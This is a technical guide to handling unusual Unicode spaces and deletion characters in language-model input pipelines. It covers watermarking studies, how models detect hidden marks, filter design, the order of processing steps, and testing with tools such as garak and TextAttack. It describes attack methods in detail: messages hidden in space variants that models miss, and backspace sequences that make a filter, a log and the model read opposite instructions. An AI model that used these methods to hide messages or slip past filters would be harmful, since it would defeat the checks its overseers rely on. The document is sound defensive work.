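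A more elaborate method hides a message. Hellmeier, Norkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Innamark*, replace every ordinary space with one of five variants: the three-per-em, punctuation, thin, narrow no-break and medium mathematical spaces. One of the five marks the start of each copy of the message. The other four stand for the digits 0 to 3, so four spaces can represent any byte. The letter J, for example, has the code 74:

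74 = 2 + 2×4 + 0×16 + 1×64

The program writes J as four spaces that stand for the digits 2, 2, 0 and 1. If the text has more spaces than the message needs, the program starts the message again.

The researchers chose the five by comparing each variant's width with that of an ordinary space and checking which variants survived in common programs. All five survived in plain text files, Word files, emails and Microsoft Teams chats, and at least partly in PDFs made with Word. The no-break space survived only in plain text files, so it may disappear from a user's document before the text reaches a model, while a thin space remains. The researchers judged what readers notice from the widths, which is weaker evidence than a test with readers would be.

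*A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that marks of this kind are easy to remove by replacing specific code points with standard ones. NFKC turns all five of Innamark's spaces into U+0020, so a tokenizer or filter that applies NFKC erases the message, even if no one intended that.

### Whether models notice the marks

Hellmeier (2025), in *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods*, gave marked texts to six language models. The study covers ten ways of hiding the words "Secret Message" in a passage of dummy Latin. Some use zero-width characters or look-alike letters, but one method, Innamark, only swaps one kind of space for another. In the first test, Hellmeier asked the models whether the text contained a hidden mark.

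GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly for all ten marking methods and for the clean text. Claude Sonnet 4 missed only Innamark, which replaces ordinary spaces with other space characters. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Teuken 7B, a European open model, missed Innamark and several others. Innamark was therefore the hardest of the ten methods for these models to detect.

A model that answers "No" may still have received the unusual spaces. GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps them, so GPT-4o either failed to use them or did not count them as a mark. Comparing token numbers is therefore more reliable than asking a model whether a text looks normal.

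Hellmeier also asked the models to extract the message. Given only the name of the method, no model fully succeeded. Given the code that writes and reads the mark, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both returned "Secret Message" from the Innamark text. Decoding it properly requires telling four kinds of space apart at 56 places, four for each of the 14 characters. But "Secret Message" is easy to guess, so a random string would have made a better test. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered with some version of "Hello" or "Hello World" in seven cases, which suggests that models do guess stock phrases.

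The study used one text and one message, and gave each model each prompt once. It measured whether models notice unusual spaces, but not whether the spaces make them worse at other tasks. None of the studies of hidden marks described here compares a model's accuracy on the same questions with ordinary spaces and with space variants.

### Why results for extra spaces don't carry over

It is tempting to fill this gap with results for extra ordinary spaces, since both changes leave the words intact. But the two changes reach the model in different forms:

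| Text | Pieces under GPT-2's pattern |
|---|---|
| pay[0020]now | pay + [0020]now |
| pay[0020][0020]now | pay + [0020] + [0020]now |
| pay[2009]now | pay + [2009] + now |

An extra ordinary space adds a token but leaves "now" with its usual leading space, while a thin space removes that leading space. Hamilton and Mimno's work suggests this could matter, but they tested the tokens a model writes in its answer, not those it reads in a prompt.

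NFKC normalisation converts a thin space to an ordinary one but doesn't remove an extra ordinary space, while a program that collapses runs of U+0020 removes the extra space but leaves the thin one. A system can therefore be protected against one change but not the other. We also can't tell from the IndicDetect results which change does more harm, because a detector may react strongly to a rare character that a chat model has learned to ignore.

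Space variants also differ in where they appear in training text, so a result for one may not hold for another. Double spaces are common in program code and older typed documents, while thin spaces appear mostly in professionally typeset text. The ideographic space is normal in Japanese but rare in English, so its effect may depend on the language around it.

### Changed answers, worse answers and chance

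Many tests of spacing count how often an answer changes. This count is usually larger than the loss of accuracy, because some changes correct a mistake or replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose a spacing change alters 60 answers out of 1,000. If 25 go from right to wrong, 20 from wrong to right and 15 from one wrong answer to another, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

*What's the Difference?* (2025) describes a test of 500 questions about opinions, which have no right answer, in three prompt layouts. With added whitespace, about half of the model's answers agreed with the stated opinion, the same as with a newline between the parts of the prompt. But 12% of the answers with added whitespace contained "However" and "note", compared with 3% in the newline layout. The added whitespace appears to have changed the style of the answers but not how often they agreed. Using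 a double bar as the separator had a much more serious effect, with 92% of the answers disagreeing.

Answers can also change when the prompt stays the same. Models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at the lowest temperature, small differences in how a server processes requests can alter an answer. Hellmeier used a temperature of 1.0 where the model allowed it and warns that repeating the tests could give different results.

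To correct for this, a tester should run both the original and the altered prompt twice. Let D be the share of questions on which two runs give different answers. The effect of the space is then:

effect = D(original, altered) − [D(original, original) + D(altered, altered)] ÷ 2

If 8% of answers differ between the original and the altered prompt, 5% between two runs of the original, and 6% between two runs of the altered prompt, the effect is 8% minus the average of 5% and 6%, or 2.5 percentage points. If the runs are independent and the space makes no difference, the result is zero on average.

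Subtracting only the original prompt's run-to-run variation can hide a real effect. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to the original prompt 60% of the time and to the altered one 90% of the time. Two runs of the original differ 48% of the time, but an original and an altered run differ only 42% of the time, because the model answers the altered prompt more consistently. Subtracting 48 from 42 gives −6 points, as if the space had no effect. Two runs of the altered prompt differ 18% of the time, so the full formula subtracts the average of 48 and 18, which gives 42 − 33 = 9 points.

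## Choosing what to do with each character

A system can treat an unusual character in four ways: remove it, replace it, carry out its action, or reject the text that contains it. Choosing wrongly can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The best choice depends largely on the text's source, which determines what characters the text can contain and what its author saw.

### Where the characters can enter

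Space variants can reach a language model through input fields, direct API calls, uploaded files, web pages, and the results of tools, which are programs the model runs. These sources differ in how they handle deletion characters, as the table shows.

| Route | Backspace, U+0008 | Delete, U+007F | Carriage return without a line feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing in a web page | pressing the key stores nothing | pressing the key stores nothing | a multi-line text box turns a pasted one into a line feed |
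| JSON, used by most APIs and tools | allowed as `\b` or `\u0008` | allowed, with or without an escape | allowed as `\r` |
| XML 1.0, used inside many office files | forbidden, even as a numeric code | allowed but discouraged | becomes a line feed unless written as `&#13;` |
| HTML | an error, but the browser keeps it | an error, but the browser keeps it | becomes a line feed unless written as `&#13;` |
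| Plain text, source code, saved logs | allowed | allowed | allowed |

JSON does not keep these characters out, because its specification lets a string contain any code point, as Bray and Hoffman point out in *RFC 9839*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published RFC 9839, a proposed internet standard on which characters a text field should accept, in August 2025, according to the revision history in the IETF's *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets* (2025).

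XML 1.0 excludes backspace and most other ASCII control characters, so a Word file can't contain a backspace as ordinary text. Excel files use their own notation for it, `_x0008_`, which a spreadsheet reader may turn back into a real backspace.

Text copied from a terminal has usually lost its hidden letters, but text copied from a text editor or a web page may still include the decoy letter and the backspace. In 2023, Breitenbach and colleagues could not submit a literal backspace through ChatGPT's web page, although the API accepted thousands. A service that offers both therefore needs its filter on the server, since a check in the web page doesn't cover the API.

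Carriage returns need more care because browsers submit every line break in a traditional web form as a carriage return followed by a line feed. A rule that refuses every carriage return would refuse every multi-line message sent this way.

Tool results are the most likely source of deletion characters in normal use. A model that runs a build command may receive a progress bar with hundreds of carriage returns, which JSON preserves. The UK Department for Education's *Processing User Input (input validation and sanitisation)* tells developers to sanitise all input regardless of its source, which is good advice here because developers often trust the output of their own tools.

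### Four treatments of one sentence

Suppose a message contains "I do not", then seven backspaces, then " authorise this". "I do not" has eight characters, including the spaces, so the backspaces reach back to just after the "I".

| Treatment | What the system does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strip | removes each backspace | I do not authorise this |
| Map | replaces each backspace with another character, such as the replacement character U+FFFD | "I do not", seven marks, " authorise this" |
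| Resolve | carries out the backspaces | I authorise this |
| Reject | refuses the message and asks the sender to correct it | no text reaches the model |

Stripping the backspaces and resolving them give opposite instructions, and there is no way to tell from the stored text which one the sender meant. The message appears as "I authorise this" in a terminal and as "I do not authorise this" in the released version of Firefox, which hides the backspaces but keeps the letters. Safari shows all the letters with visible marks among them.

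A simple calculation helps with the choice. Let p be the probability that the sender's display hid the words "do not", L the cost of acting on the wrong reading, and r the cost of asking the sender to retype the message. The expected costs are:

- strip: p × L
- resolve: (1 − p) × L
- reject: r

If a wrong reading is 100 times as bad as a retyped message, rejection does the least expected harm whenever p is between 0.01 and 0.99. A chat service is rarely more than 99% sure how the text was displayed, so rejection is the safer default for prose. It also inconveniences few people, because pressing the Backspace key doesn't put a backspace character in the message.

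For a terminal log, however, resolving is the better choice. The text was written for a terminal, so p is close to 1, and there is usually nobody to ask for a corrected version.

The refusal message should identify what to fix, because "Invalid input" is little help to someone who can't see the character. An API can return the code point and its position. A chat page can show the part of the sentence before the first backspace, with a request to retype the rest.

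Mapping is a reasonable substitute when text has no sender to ask, as with a web page or a tool result. It keeps all the letters and shows the model that something was there. But later steps must not remove the replacement, and BERT-style cleaning deletes U+FFFD. A classifier that uses this cleaning would receive "I do not authorise this", just as if the system had stripped the backspaces.

A developer might instead replace each backspace with a visible `\b`. In the Dropbox tests, long runs of `\b` made GPT-3.5 ignore a question, but real backspaces did not, so the replacement could make a harmless input harmful. A single label for the whole run, such as "[7 backspaces]", avoids the repetition.

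### Resolving as an editor or as a terminal

Some programs delete the previous character when they reach a backspace, as a text editor does when someone presses the key. A terminal only moves its cursor back, and later text overwrites what was there. Both methods give the same result for the "authorise" sentence because the new text is long enough to cover the old.

They disagree if the text after the seven backspaces is " can". An editor's method deletes " do not" and gives "I can". A terminal writes the four new characters over " do ", leaves "not" in place, and shows "I cannot". A filter for terminal logs should therefore copy the terminal's method, as this short Python function does:

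```python
def resolve(text):
    lines, row, col = [], [], 0
    for ch in text:
        if ch == "\n":
            lines.append("".join(row))
            row, col = [], 0
        elif ch == "\b":
            col = max(col - 1, 0)
        elif ch == "\r":
            col = 0
        else:
            row[col:col + 1] = [ch]
            col += 1
    return "\n".join(lines + ["".join(row)])
```

The variable `row` holds the letters on the current line, and `col` holds the cursor's position. A backspace or carriage return changes `col` but not `row`.

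The function gives every code point one column, so it miscounts the columns for combining accents, tabs and wide Chinese or Japanese characters. It also ignores line wrapping and the commands, beginning with the control character U+001B, that change colours or move the cursor up the screen. Logs that contain those commands need a full terminal emulator.

Resolving also discards text that may matter. A terminal log might contain "Test 14 failed", a carriage return and a longer message about test 15. The second message overwrites the first, so the resolved log omits the failure, as the screen did. A developer who wants a model to diagnose the problem may prefer to replace each carriage return with a line feed, which keeps every message but makes the prompt longer.

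### A table of defaults

The table gives a default for each use. "Keep" means to leave the character unchanged, and "flag" means to keep it but tell the user or the model where it is. "Chat" means prose in English or another language that doesn't depend on unusual spaces.

| Character | Chat | Multilingual text | Source code | Terminal logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space variants | map to U+0020 | keep U+00A0, U+1680, U+202F and U+3000; map the rest | keep and flag | map to U+0020 |
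| Tab | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Line feed | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Other line characters (U+000B, U+000C, U+0085, U+2028, U+2029) | map to line feed | map to line feed | keep form feed; flag the rest | map to line feed |
| Backspace | reject | reject | reject | resolve |
| Delete | reject or strip | reject or strip | reject | strip |
| Carriage return before a line feed | strip | strip | keep in files, strip in messages | strip |
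| Any other carriage return | map to line feed | map to line feed | flag | resolve, or map to line feed |

Stripping a space variant is wrong because it joins words, turning "pay now" into "paynow". Mapping it to an ordinary space keeps the gap but allows a line to break at what was a no-break space, so a system that edits French text for publication should keep the no-break spaces. In Mongolian, the narrow no-break space separates a suffix from its word and can affect the shape of the letters, so replacing it can cause a visible mistake.

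Stripping the delete character is usually safe because common displays don't hide the letter before it. Rejecting it is simpler for developers who want one rule for both deletion characters.

Source code needs more cautious filtering of spaces because an unusual space may be the problem the user wants to solve. A no-break space between two words of code causes an error in Python but not in JavaScript. If a user pastes such a line of Python into a chat and the filter replaces the space, the model receives correct code and can't explain the error.

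Line characters can also change what code does. JavaScript treats U+2028 as the end of a line, so the character also ends a comment that started with two slashes. In an editor that doesn't show a line break there, an instruction after U+2028 looks like part of the comment, but the browser runs it. Replacing the character with a line feed would show the model the real structure, though a reviewer would still see the misleading version.

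Replacing characters in code causes problems for AI tools that edit files. Many of these tools require the model to quote the passage it wants to change, then search the file for that exact text. If the model received an ordinary space where the file has a no-break space, its quotation won't match. The tool should keep the original character and tell the model about it in a separate note.

Breitenbach and colleagues similarly advise developers to suit the filter to the input and the model, and to consider a mode that accepts all characters for work such as evaluating source code. The user or the developer should turn that mode on, because if a program guesses from the text whether it is code, an attacker can wrap a message in code formatting to get the weaker filter.

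### Mapping spaces without NFKC

Many developers use NFKC to replace unusual spaces because nearly every programming language includes it. It also converts full-width letters and some other look-alikes, which can help a model, but it changes many other characters that have nothing to do with spaces:

| Original text | After NFKC | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10² | 102 | ten squared becomes one hundred and two |
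| 5½ | 51⁄2 | five and a half looks like 51 divided by 2 |
| bold x and italic x in a formula | two ordinary x's | a vector and a number can look the same |
| it´s, with an acute accent typed as an apostrophe | "it", a space, a combining accent, "s" | a new space splits the word |

The last row shows that NFKC can create a spacing problem as well as remove one. It replaces a free-standing accent with an ordinary space plus a combining accent, because Unicode lists that sequence as the accent's compatibility equivalent.

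Security guides often recommend NFKC for the narrower purpose of validating input. *IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them*, a secure-coding rule for Java from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, says NFKC is often the most suitable form for this. *STR00-G*, a coding rule from the insurance-software company Guidewire, also recommends NFKC for validation but notes that the W3C recommends NFC for web content. Guidewire warns that careless normalisation can remove distinctions that affect meaning.

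NFKC normalization turns a superscript into an ordinary digit. This does little harm when a system is checking a username or product code against a rule, but it can change the meaning of text given to a language model. For example, a question about 10² becomes a question about 102.

The narrower choice is to map only the 16 space variants. In Python, this expression replaces every character in Unicode's "space separator" category with U+0020:

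`"".join(" " if unicodedata.category(c) == "Zs" else c for c in text)`

Replacing each unusual space with an ordinary one leaves superscripts, fractions and accents alone and, unlike NFKC, converts the Ogham space mark. Each replacement swaps one character for one other, so character positions don't change and a program can still report where an error occurs in the original text. The IETF's password rules similarly replace every unusual space with an ordinary one, then apply NFC, which is milder than NFKC.

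Developers who need protection against look-alike letters can run the safety filter on both the text the model will receive and an NFKC copy, and block the message if either version triggers the filter. Because the copy is only for detection, the model still receives 10² as the user wrote it, not 102.

### The order of operations

The same treatments can give different results in a different order. This sequence suits most systems:

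1. Decode the bytes, refuse invalid ones, and parse the JSON exactly once.
2. Treat each piece of outside text separately, before adding it to the prompt template.
3. Turn each carriage return and line feed pair into a line feed, then resolve or reject the deletion characters.
4. Map the remaining line characters and spaces, and apply any Unicode normalisation.
5. Check the result against a list of allowed characters, then run the safety filter.
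6. Send that same text to the model, the log and the display.

Separate treatment in step 2 matters because backspaces can reach past the start of a user's message. If the system put the message into a template before resolving the whole prompt, a message beginning with enough backspaces could overwrite the developer's instructions. Language models did not carry out deletions in the published tests, but a resolver run after the template is filled would.

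Deletion characters must be resolved before normalisation because NFKC can change the number of characters. Suppose a log contains "5½", a backspace and "kg". Applying the backspace first gives "5kg", as the terminal showed. If NFKC runs first, it turns ½ into three characters, the backspace deletes only the last of them, and the result is "51⁄kg". Any rule that strips all control characters must also run after deletions are resolved, because it would remove the backspace and leave the text that the backspace was hiding.

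Normalisation should come before validation because it can create characters that the check is meant to find. In the example from SEI's rule, NFKC turns U+FE64, a small less-than sign, into the ordinary one. If a program looks for HTML tags first and normalises afterwards, a tag written with the small sign passes the check and then becomes a real tag. Under *pyscg-0044*, a Python rule from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), developers should likewise convert input to a standard form before validating it. In a language-model system, normalising after the check could turn full-width brackets and bars into a marker that separates parts of a prompt.

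For step 5, Bray and Hoffman provide a ready-made list called Unicode Assignables. It includes tab, line feed and carriage return but excludes the other 62 control characters, such as backspace and delete. U+000B, U+000C and U+0085 are also among those excluded, so step 4 has to turn them into line feeds first. The list includes every space variant and all the zero-width characters, so it can't replace the mapping.

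A list of allowed characters is more dependable than a blocklist of characters that looked invisible in a test. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. The researchers kept 130 that had no visible effect but warn that some of these may be visible in other browsers or editors. A blocklist built from the 130 would miss characters that are invisible only in other programs.

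### Why every component needs the same text

A simple filter that searches for "transfer" won't find the word if it is stored with an x and a backspace after the s. If a later program applies the backspace and deletes the x, the model receives "transfer", which is not the text the filter checked.

A filter and a model can receive different instructions if the filter gets the text with backspaces applied and the model gets the original. If a message consists of "I do not ", seven backspaces and "authorise this", the filter checks "I authorise this", but the model also receives "do not" and the backspaces. The model might then refuse an action even though the filter and the log show it as approved and a human supervisor believes it is.

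A chat page that displays the user's message after cleaning gives the user a chance to notice a changed word. If it displays the original instead, the user may not see why the model gave a strange answer. A system that searches stored documents needs to clean documents and queries the same way, or a search for "500 euros" will miss every copy with a no-break space.

Investigators may still need the original text. A developer can store it separately, in escaped form and with restricted access, along with the filter version that cleaned it. Ordinary logs should contain the cleaned text, so that anyone reading them sees what the model received.

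### Escape sequences in code and file paths

A visible backslash followed by b is ordinary text, and source code contains many such pairs. The safest rule is to decode JSON once, when the message arrives, and leave every remaining backslash alone.

Decoding text twice can create the characters the filter is supposed to remove. The Windows path `C:\backup` becomes `C:`, a backspace and `ackup`, which a resolver turns into `Cackup`. `C:\reports` becomes `C:`, a carriage return and `eports`, and a terminal shows only `eports`. If damaged paths like these appear in a log, a developer should look for double decoding before suspecting an attack.

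Deleting the visible sequences is unreliable even when no code is at risk. If the text contains `\\bb`, a single pass removes the `\b` in the middle, and the remaining backslash and b form another `\b`. The program would have to repeat the removal until nothing changed.

A filter that removes backspaces after the JSON is decoded will catch them even if an attacker wrote them as escape sequences. Bray and Hoffman note that a restriction on characters applies to the data, however they are escaped in the JSON, so `\b` and `\u0008` both count as backspace after parsing. A filter that runs on the raw JSON has to recognise every way of writing the character.

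In the Dropbox tests, long runs of visible sequences such as `\b` caused problems because of the number of copies. Limiting message length or repeated text addresses this better than banning `\b`.

### Rendering the text and reading it back

Boucher and colleagues proposed a general defence that avoids most character-by-character decisions. The system draws the text as an image, reads it with optical character recognition (OCR), and passes the recognised text to the model. In principle, the model then receives the text a person would see, whatever code points the original contained.

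They tested the OCR defence on the English-to-French model with the 500 altered sentences they had made for each class of attack. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used look-alike letters. It did not require retraining the translation model. However, it lowered the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference, by 6.2% on unaltered sentences, because the OCR program sometimes misread clean text.

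The perfect result for deletions is little evidence that OCR works against them, because the researchers' program resolved the control characters in Python before it drew the image, so the image never contained the decoy letters. Resolving the characters without using OCR should have stopped the same attacks and avoided the 6.2% loss. If the program had drawn the text as a browser does, the decoys would have appeared in the image and OCR would have read them as ordinary letters.

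A developer who uses this defence therefore still has to decide, as with the "authorise" sentence, whether the image should imitate a terminal or a browser. The test also used only one font, and the researchers had specially trained the OCR program on it. A real user's display may differ from both the imitated display and the test font.

The experiment didn't test space variants. OCR would probably turn most of them into ordinary spaces, but the one-line mapping does that too. OCR can also lose code indentation or confuse a zero with a capital O.

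*When Vision Fails* (2023) shows further limits of OCR and of models that read text as images. It attacks them by adding diacritical marks, such as accents, to the letters. In a user study, the marks did not affect people's ability to read the text. The paper also describes practical difficulties with models that read text as images: a long text doesn't fit in one fixed-size image, so a program has to divide it, and the drawing software has to handle control characters correctly.

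Rendering text as an image and reading it back with optical character recognition is most useful when look-alike letters are the main threat and small recognition errors do little harm. For deletion characters, resolving them directly takes less computation. Boucher and colleagues suggest doing this before the text reaches the model, or issuing a warning, and doubt that many uses need these characters as valid input.

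### Where official guidance agrees and disagrees

Current guidance supports cleaning input but gives no complete rule for spaces and deletion characters. Bray and Hoffman come closest for deletion characters. They consider it reasonable to reject text that contains problematic characters or to replace those characters with placeholders. They call silently deleting an ill-formed part of a string a known security risk. That warning doesn't strictly cover a backspace, which is a valid character, but the same caution makes sense, as the "authorise" sentence shows.

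They don't recommend their list for every purpose. For text that people will read, they point to stricter rules from PRECIS, an earlier IETF framework. W3C's internationalisation group noted in its *Last Call* review that the draft didn't mention two line-ending characters, U+2028 and U+2029, which software supports poorly. The published version doesn't mention them either, and its list accepts both.

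The Department for Education tells developers to accept only what they expect and to "reject or drop anything else", without preferring either option. Dropping a whole field is safe if the program reports the omission. Dropping a single backspace from a sentence can change its meaning, as happened with the stripping that produced "I do not authorise this".

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, offers more general guidance for AI systems. Its *Input threats* lists the handling of anomalous input among its controls, along with monitoring and limits on use. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a catalogue of testable security requirements. A developer can write a character rule in the same form, for example "no backspace from any input route reaches the model".

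Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives more detailed advice, but about different characters. Its *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* covers tag characters, invisible code points that can spell out hidden instructions. The sample programs remove these but leave every space variant and backspace in place. *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* covers harmful requests written in visible codes such as base64 or Morse. Following both would prevent neither the "500 euros" problem nor the "authorise" problem.

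Removing tag characters in a single pass can leave hidden characters in the text. Java stores each tag character as a pair of 16-bit units called surrogates. If an attacker puts one complete pair between the two halves of another, removing the inner pair joins the halves into a new hidden character. The program in AWS's tag-character guidance therefore repeats the removal until the text stops changing. It also silently deletes unpaired halves because some models can reconstruct a character from them, although Bray and Hoffman warn about silent deletion.

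The corrected Java sample has a bug that deletes some valid characters. It cuts each code point down to 16 bits before testing for surrogates, so the rare Chinese characters from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF, for example, look like surrogates and would be deleted. Developers who copy a published filter should test it on text in the languages their users write.

AWS also offers Bedrock Guardrails, a service for screening prompts and answers. A "denied topic" in Guardrails can detect or block a message with tag characters, but it can't remove the characters and pass the message on, so it is close to rejection. AWS advises customers to check it for false alarms on their normal traffic.

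Filtering characters cannot stop an attack written in ordinary characters. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested a broad filter against attempts to sway a model's choice between named options. The filter applied NFKC, removed control and format characters, replaced look-alike letters and deleted suspicious sentences. Its developers had the list of attack types in mind when they wrote it. Neither this filter nor the other pre-processing defences reduced the success of two types of attack that the paper calls floods.

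## Testing the filter and keeping it working

A filter that works on its own can still fail in the running system, because a web form, file parser or prompt template may change the characters before or after the filter runs. The most informative test is to send pairs of inputs through the whole system, where each pair is an ordinary text and a copy that looks the same but contains an unusual space or a deletion character.

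### Building the pairs

1. Collect ordinary inputs in every language the system supports. Include chat messages, files and tool results, and some texts that need unusual characters, such as French prices and Japanese sentences.
2. Make the altered copies. Replace one ordinary space with a space variant, or insert a decoy letter and a backspace, and change nothing else.
3. Write down the expected result for each copy before the test starts.
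4. Send both texts by the route a user would take: the web page, the API, a file upload or a tool.
5. Capture the text just before it reaches the tokenizer and compare it with the expected result, code point by code point.
6. Compare the model's answers.

The expected result depends on the treatment the developer chose, so the two texts in a pair don't always have to match after filtering. In the table, a code point in square brackets stands for the character.

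| Treatment | Altered copy | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Pay 500[00A0]euros by Friday | the same code points as the original |
| Resolve, in a terminal log | transx[0008]fer | transfer |
| Reject, in a chat message | transx[0008]fer | an error that gives the code point and its position; no text reaches the model |
| Keep, in French text | 12[202F]500 euros | the copy, unchanged |

The set should also include texts that the filter must leave unchanged, such as 10² and `C:\backup`. Without them, a filter that damages ordinary text could pass every test.

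Developers who borrow a cleaning rule should test it with all 16 space variants. *Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline for cleaning text from scanned books, lists 15 of them for conversion to U+0020 but omits the Ogham space mark. *Indirectly Supervised English Sentence Break Prediction Using Paragraph Break Probability Estimates* (2021) describes a rule that replaces two thin spaces in a row with an ordinary space but deletes a single one. That rule may have suited the collection of web text it was written for, but it would turn "pay now" with a thin space into "paynow".

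### Comparing the text before the answers

A test can compare the cleaned text with the expected text exactly, code point by code point. It needs no call to the model, and one run is enough because a filter of this kind always gives the same output for the same input.

The comparison must use the raw code points. *Stringalign* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating transcription software, points out that the choice of normalisation affects whether two strings count as different. If a test program applies NFKC to both texts before comparing them, a thin space will match an ordinary space even if the filter did nothing.

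If both texts in a pair reach the tokenizer as the same code points, the model receives the same input twice, and any difference between its answers is run-to-run variation. Comparing answers is therefore most useful for characters the filter keeps or flags. It can also reveal text that bypasses the filter. For example, a system might clean the user's message but send the original to a search program that supplies documents to the model.

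A tester should run each prompt several times, because answers can vary even at the lowest temperature setting. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can slightly change the calculation for each request. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of 0 at all, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models. Estimates of the variation differ widely. *M-GATE* mentions changes of a few points in accuracy, while *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites double-digit percentages, so a tester should measure the variation on the system in question.

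The choice of questions affects how many runs the test needs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of variation matters most for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1. Questions the model answers confidently therefore give steadier results. But an unusual space is less likely to change a confident answer, so a test that uses only such questions can miss a real effect.

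*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that questions with one-letter answers are the easiest to score. Longer answers can be counted as different only because the model used different characters for the same text. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found eight code points used as apostrophes in text written by language models, so ordinary searches missed some of the contractions. The answers should therefore go through the same normalisation before a program compares them, but the input texts should not.

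### How many pairs to test

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent pairs and the filter handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n pairs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, p is 0.0099, about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut called the rule of three. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 pairs without a failure. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

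The bound applies to the failure rate, not to the number of failures in the next batch. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009) that people have wrongly used 3 as an upper limit on the number of future events. If the true rate is 1%, the next 300 inputs have about a 35% chance of containing four or more failures.

The pairs must also be independent and resemble the inputs the system will receive. Three hundred altered copies of one sentence mostly test that sentence. If a tester spreads 300 pairs evenly over ten languages, each language gets 30, and the upper bound for each is about 10%. Lowering that bound to about 1% takes about 300 pairs per language.

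Testing a filter on randomly chosen inputs doesn't limit what an attacker can do, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose a filter misses only the Ogham space mark, and its 300 test inputs come from normal traffic, where that character almost never appears. The filter passes every test, but an attacker who discovers the gap can get the character through every time.

Repeated attempts can also make a filter that rarely fails likely to fail at least once. The search in *Bad Characters* made about 350 attempts per input. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance of at least one success would be 97%. At 0.1% per attempt, it would still be 30%. A directed search can succeed more often than this because it builds on the attempts that came closest.

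If a filter treats each character the same way wherever it appears, testing every character is better than testing a sample. There are only 16 space variants and three deletion characters, so a program can try each one on every input route. Random pairs are still useful for finding problems that depend on the surrounding text, the language or the file format.

### What garak and TextAttack test

The testing programs garak and TextAttack can generate altered inputs of the four classes described in *Bad Characters*. Both make one change per input by default, but they test different things.

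| | garak | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Classes in a default run | all four | look-alikes only |
| Choice of changes | tries a limited number of positions | directed search with 32 versions and up to ten rounds |
| What it looks for | an answer to a harmful request that the model should refuse | a changed label, score or translation |
| Deletions | decoy and backspace | decoy and backspace |
| Visible-width space variants | none | none |

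According to its documentation, the testing tool garak aims to get past a model's refusal policies using harmful requests in English. A good result shows that the model still refused, but not that the filter cleaned the text or that the model would answer a harmless question correctly. By default, the tool tries changes at no more than 24 positions, so it may not cover every gap in a long prompt.

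The TextAttack recipe runs one class of change at a time and uses look-alikes unless the tester selects another, so a default run with no failures has not tested backspaces. The description of its deletion component lists backspace, delete and carriage return, but the code inserts only backspace, after a printable ASCII character other than a space.

The sample-size calculation above also does not apply to TextAttack's search. Each new version depends on the results of earlier ones, so 300 versions are not 300 independent trials. The search is still useful because one success proves that a weakness exists.

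The main gap in both tools is the visible-width spaces, including the no-break, thin and ideographic spaces. A short Python function can supply them:

```python
SPACES = [0x00A0, 0x1680, *range(0x2000, 0x200B),
          0x202F, 0x205F, 0x3000]

def space_copies(text):
    for i, ch in enumerate(text):
        if ch == " ":
            for cp in SPACES:
                yield i, cp, text[:i] + chr(cp) + text[i + 1:]
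```

The function produces 64 copies of "Pay 500 euros by Friday", which has four gaps between words. It builds each character from its numeric code, so an editor or copying and pasting can't silently replace the character. A tester still has to add delete characters and carriage returns.

### Passes caused by the test itself

A test can pass because common Python code replaced the unusual character before it reached the filter. The expression `" ".join(text.split())`, which programmers use to tidy text, turns every space variant into an ordinary space. By default, Python also converts a lone carriage return into a line feed when it opens a text file. The option `newline=""` prevents this.

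Larger programs change characters too. In *Date parse should accept narrow-no-break-space*, Suzuki (2022) recorded for Safari's engine that browser developers had agreed to replace the narrow no-break space (U+202F) with an ordinary space before parsing a date. Ronacher, a software developer, examined the program behind Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and found that it makes "Unicode repairs" to the model's tool calls. He doesn't list the characters affected, so a tester who uses such a program should check what it sends.

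Measuring tools can also miss characters. In *Data interference* (2025), the text-analysis program AntConc found only 2,000 of the 8,160 look-alike characters in a test file. These were letters, not spaces, but a tester who relied on its count would have missed about three quarters of them.

The best safeguard is to run the same pairs in a test environment with the filter off. The altered copy should arrive with its unusual character intact. If it doesn't, something else changed the character, and passing the test with the filter on is no evidence that the filter works. Recording the bytes at the receiving end helps to locate the change. If the test program sent the bytes C2 A0 but the server received 20, the HTTP library or something on the network route replaced the no-break space with an ordinary space.

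*Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (Czuma, 2026) used a similar method to check four services that supply biomedical abstracts. Czuma fixed a list of characters in advance, compared each service's text with the publisher's version, and then checked the raw responses to find where characters had disappeared. OpenAlex lost every unusual space because it stores an abstract as a list of words and their positions, with no record of what stood between them. Semantic Scholar kept thin spaces in 93.8% of the abstracts that had them but no-break spaces in only 8.4%.

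Czuma counted a class of characters as preserved in an abstract if at least one of them survived. That criterion is too lenient for testing a filter, which must handle every occurrence correctly.

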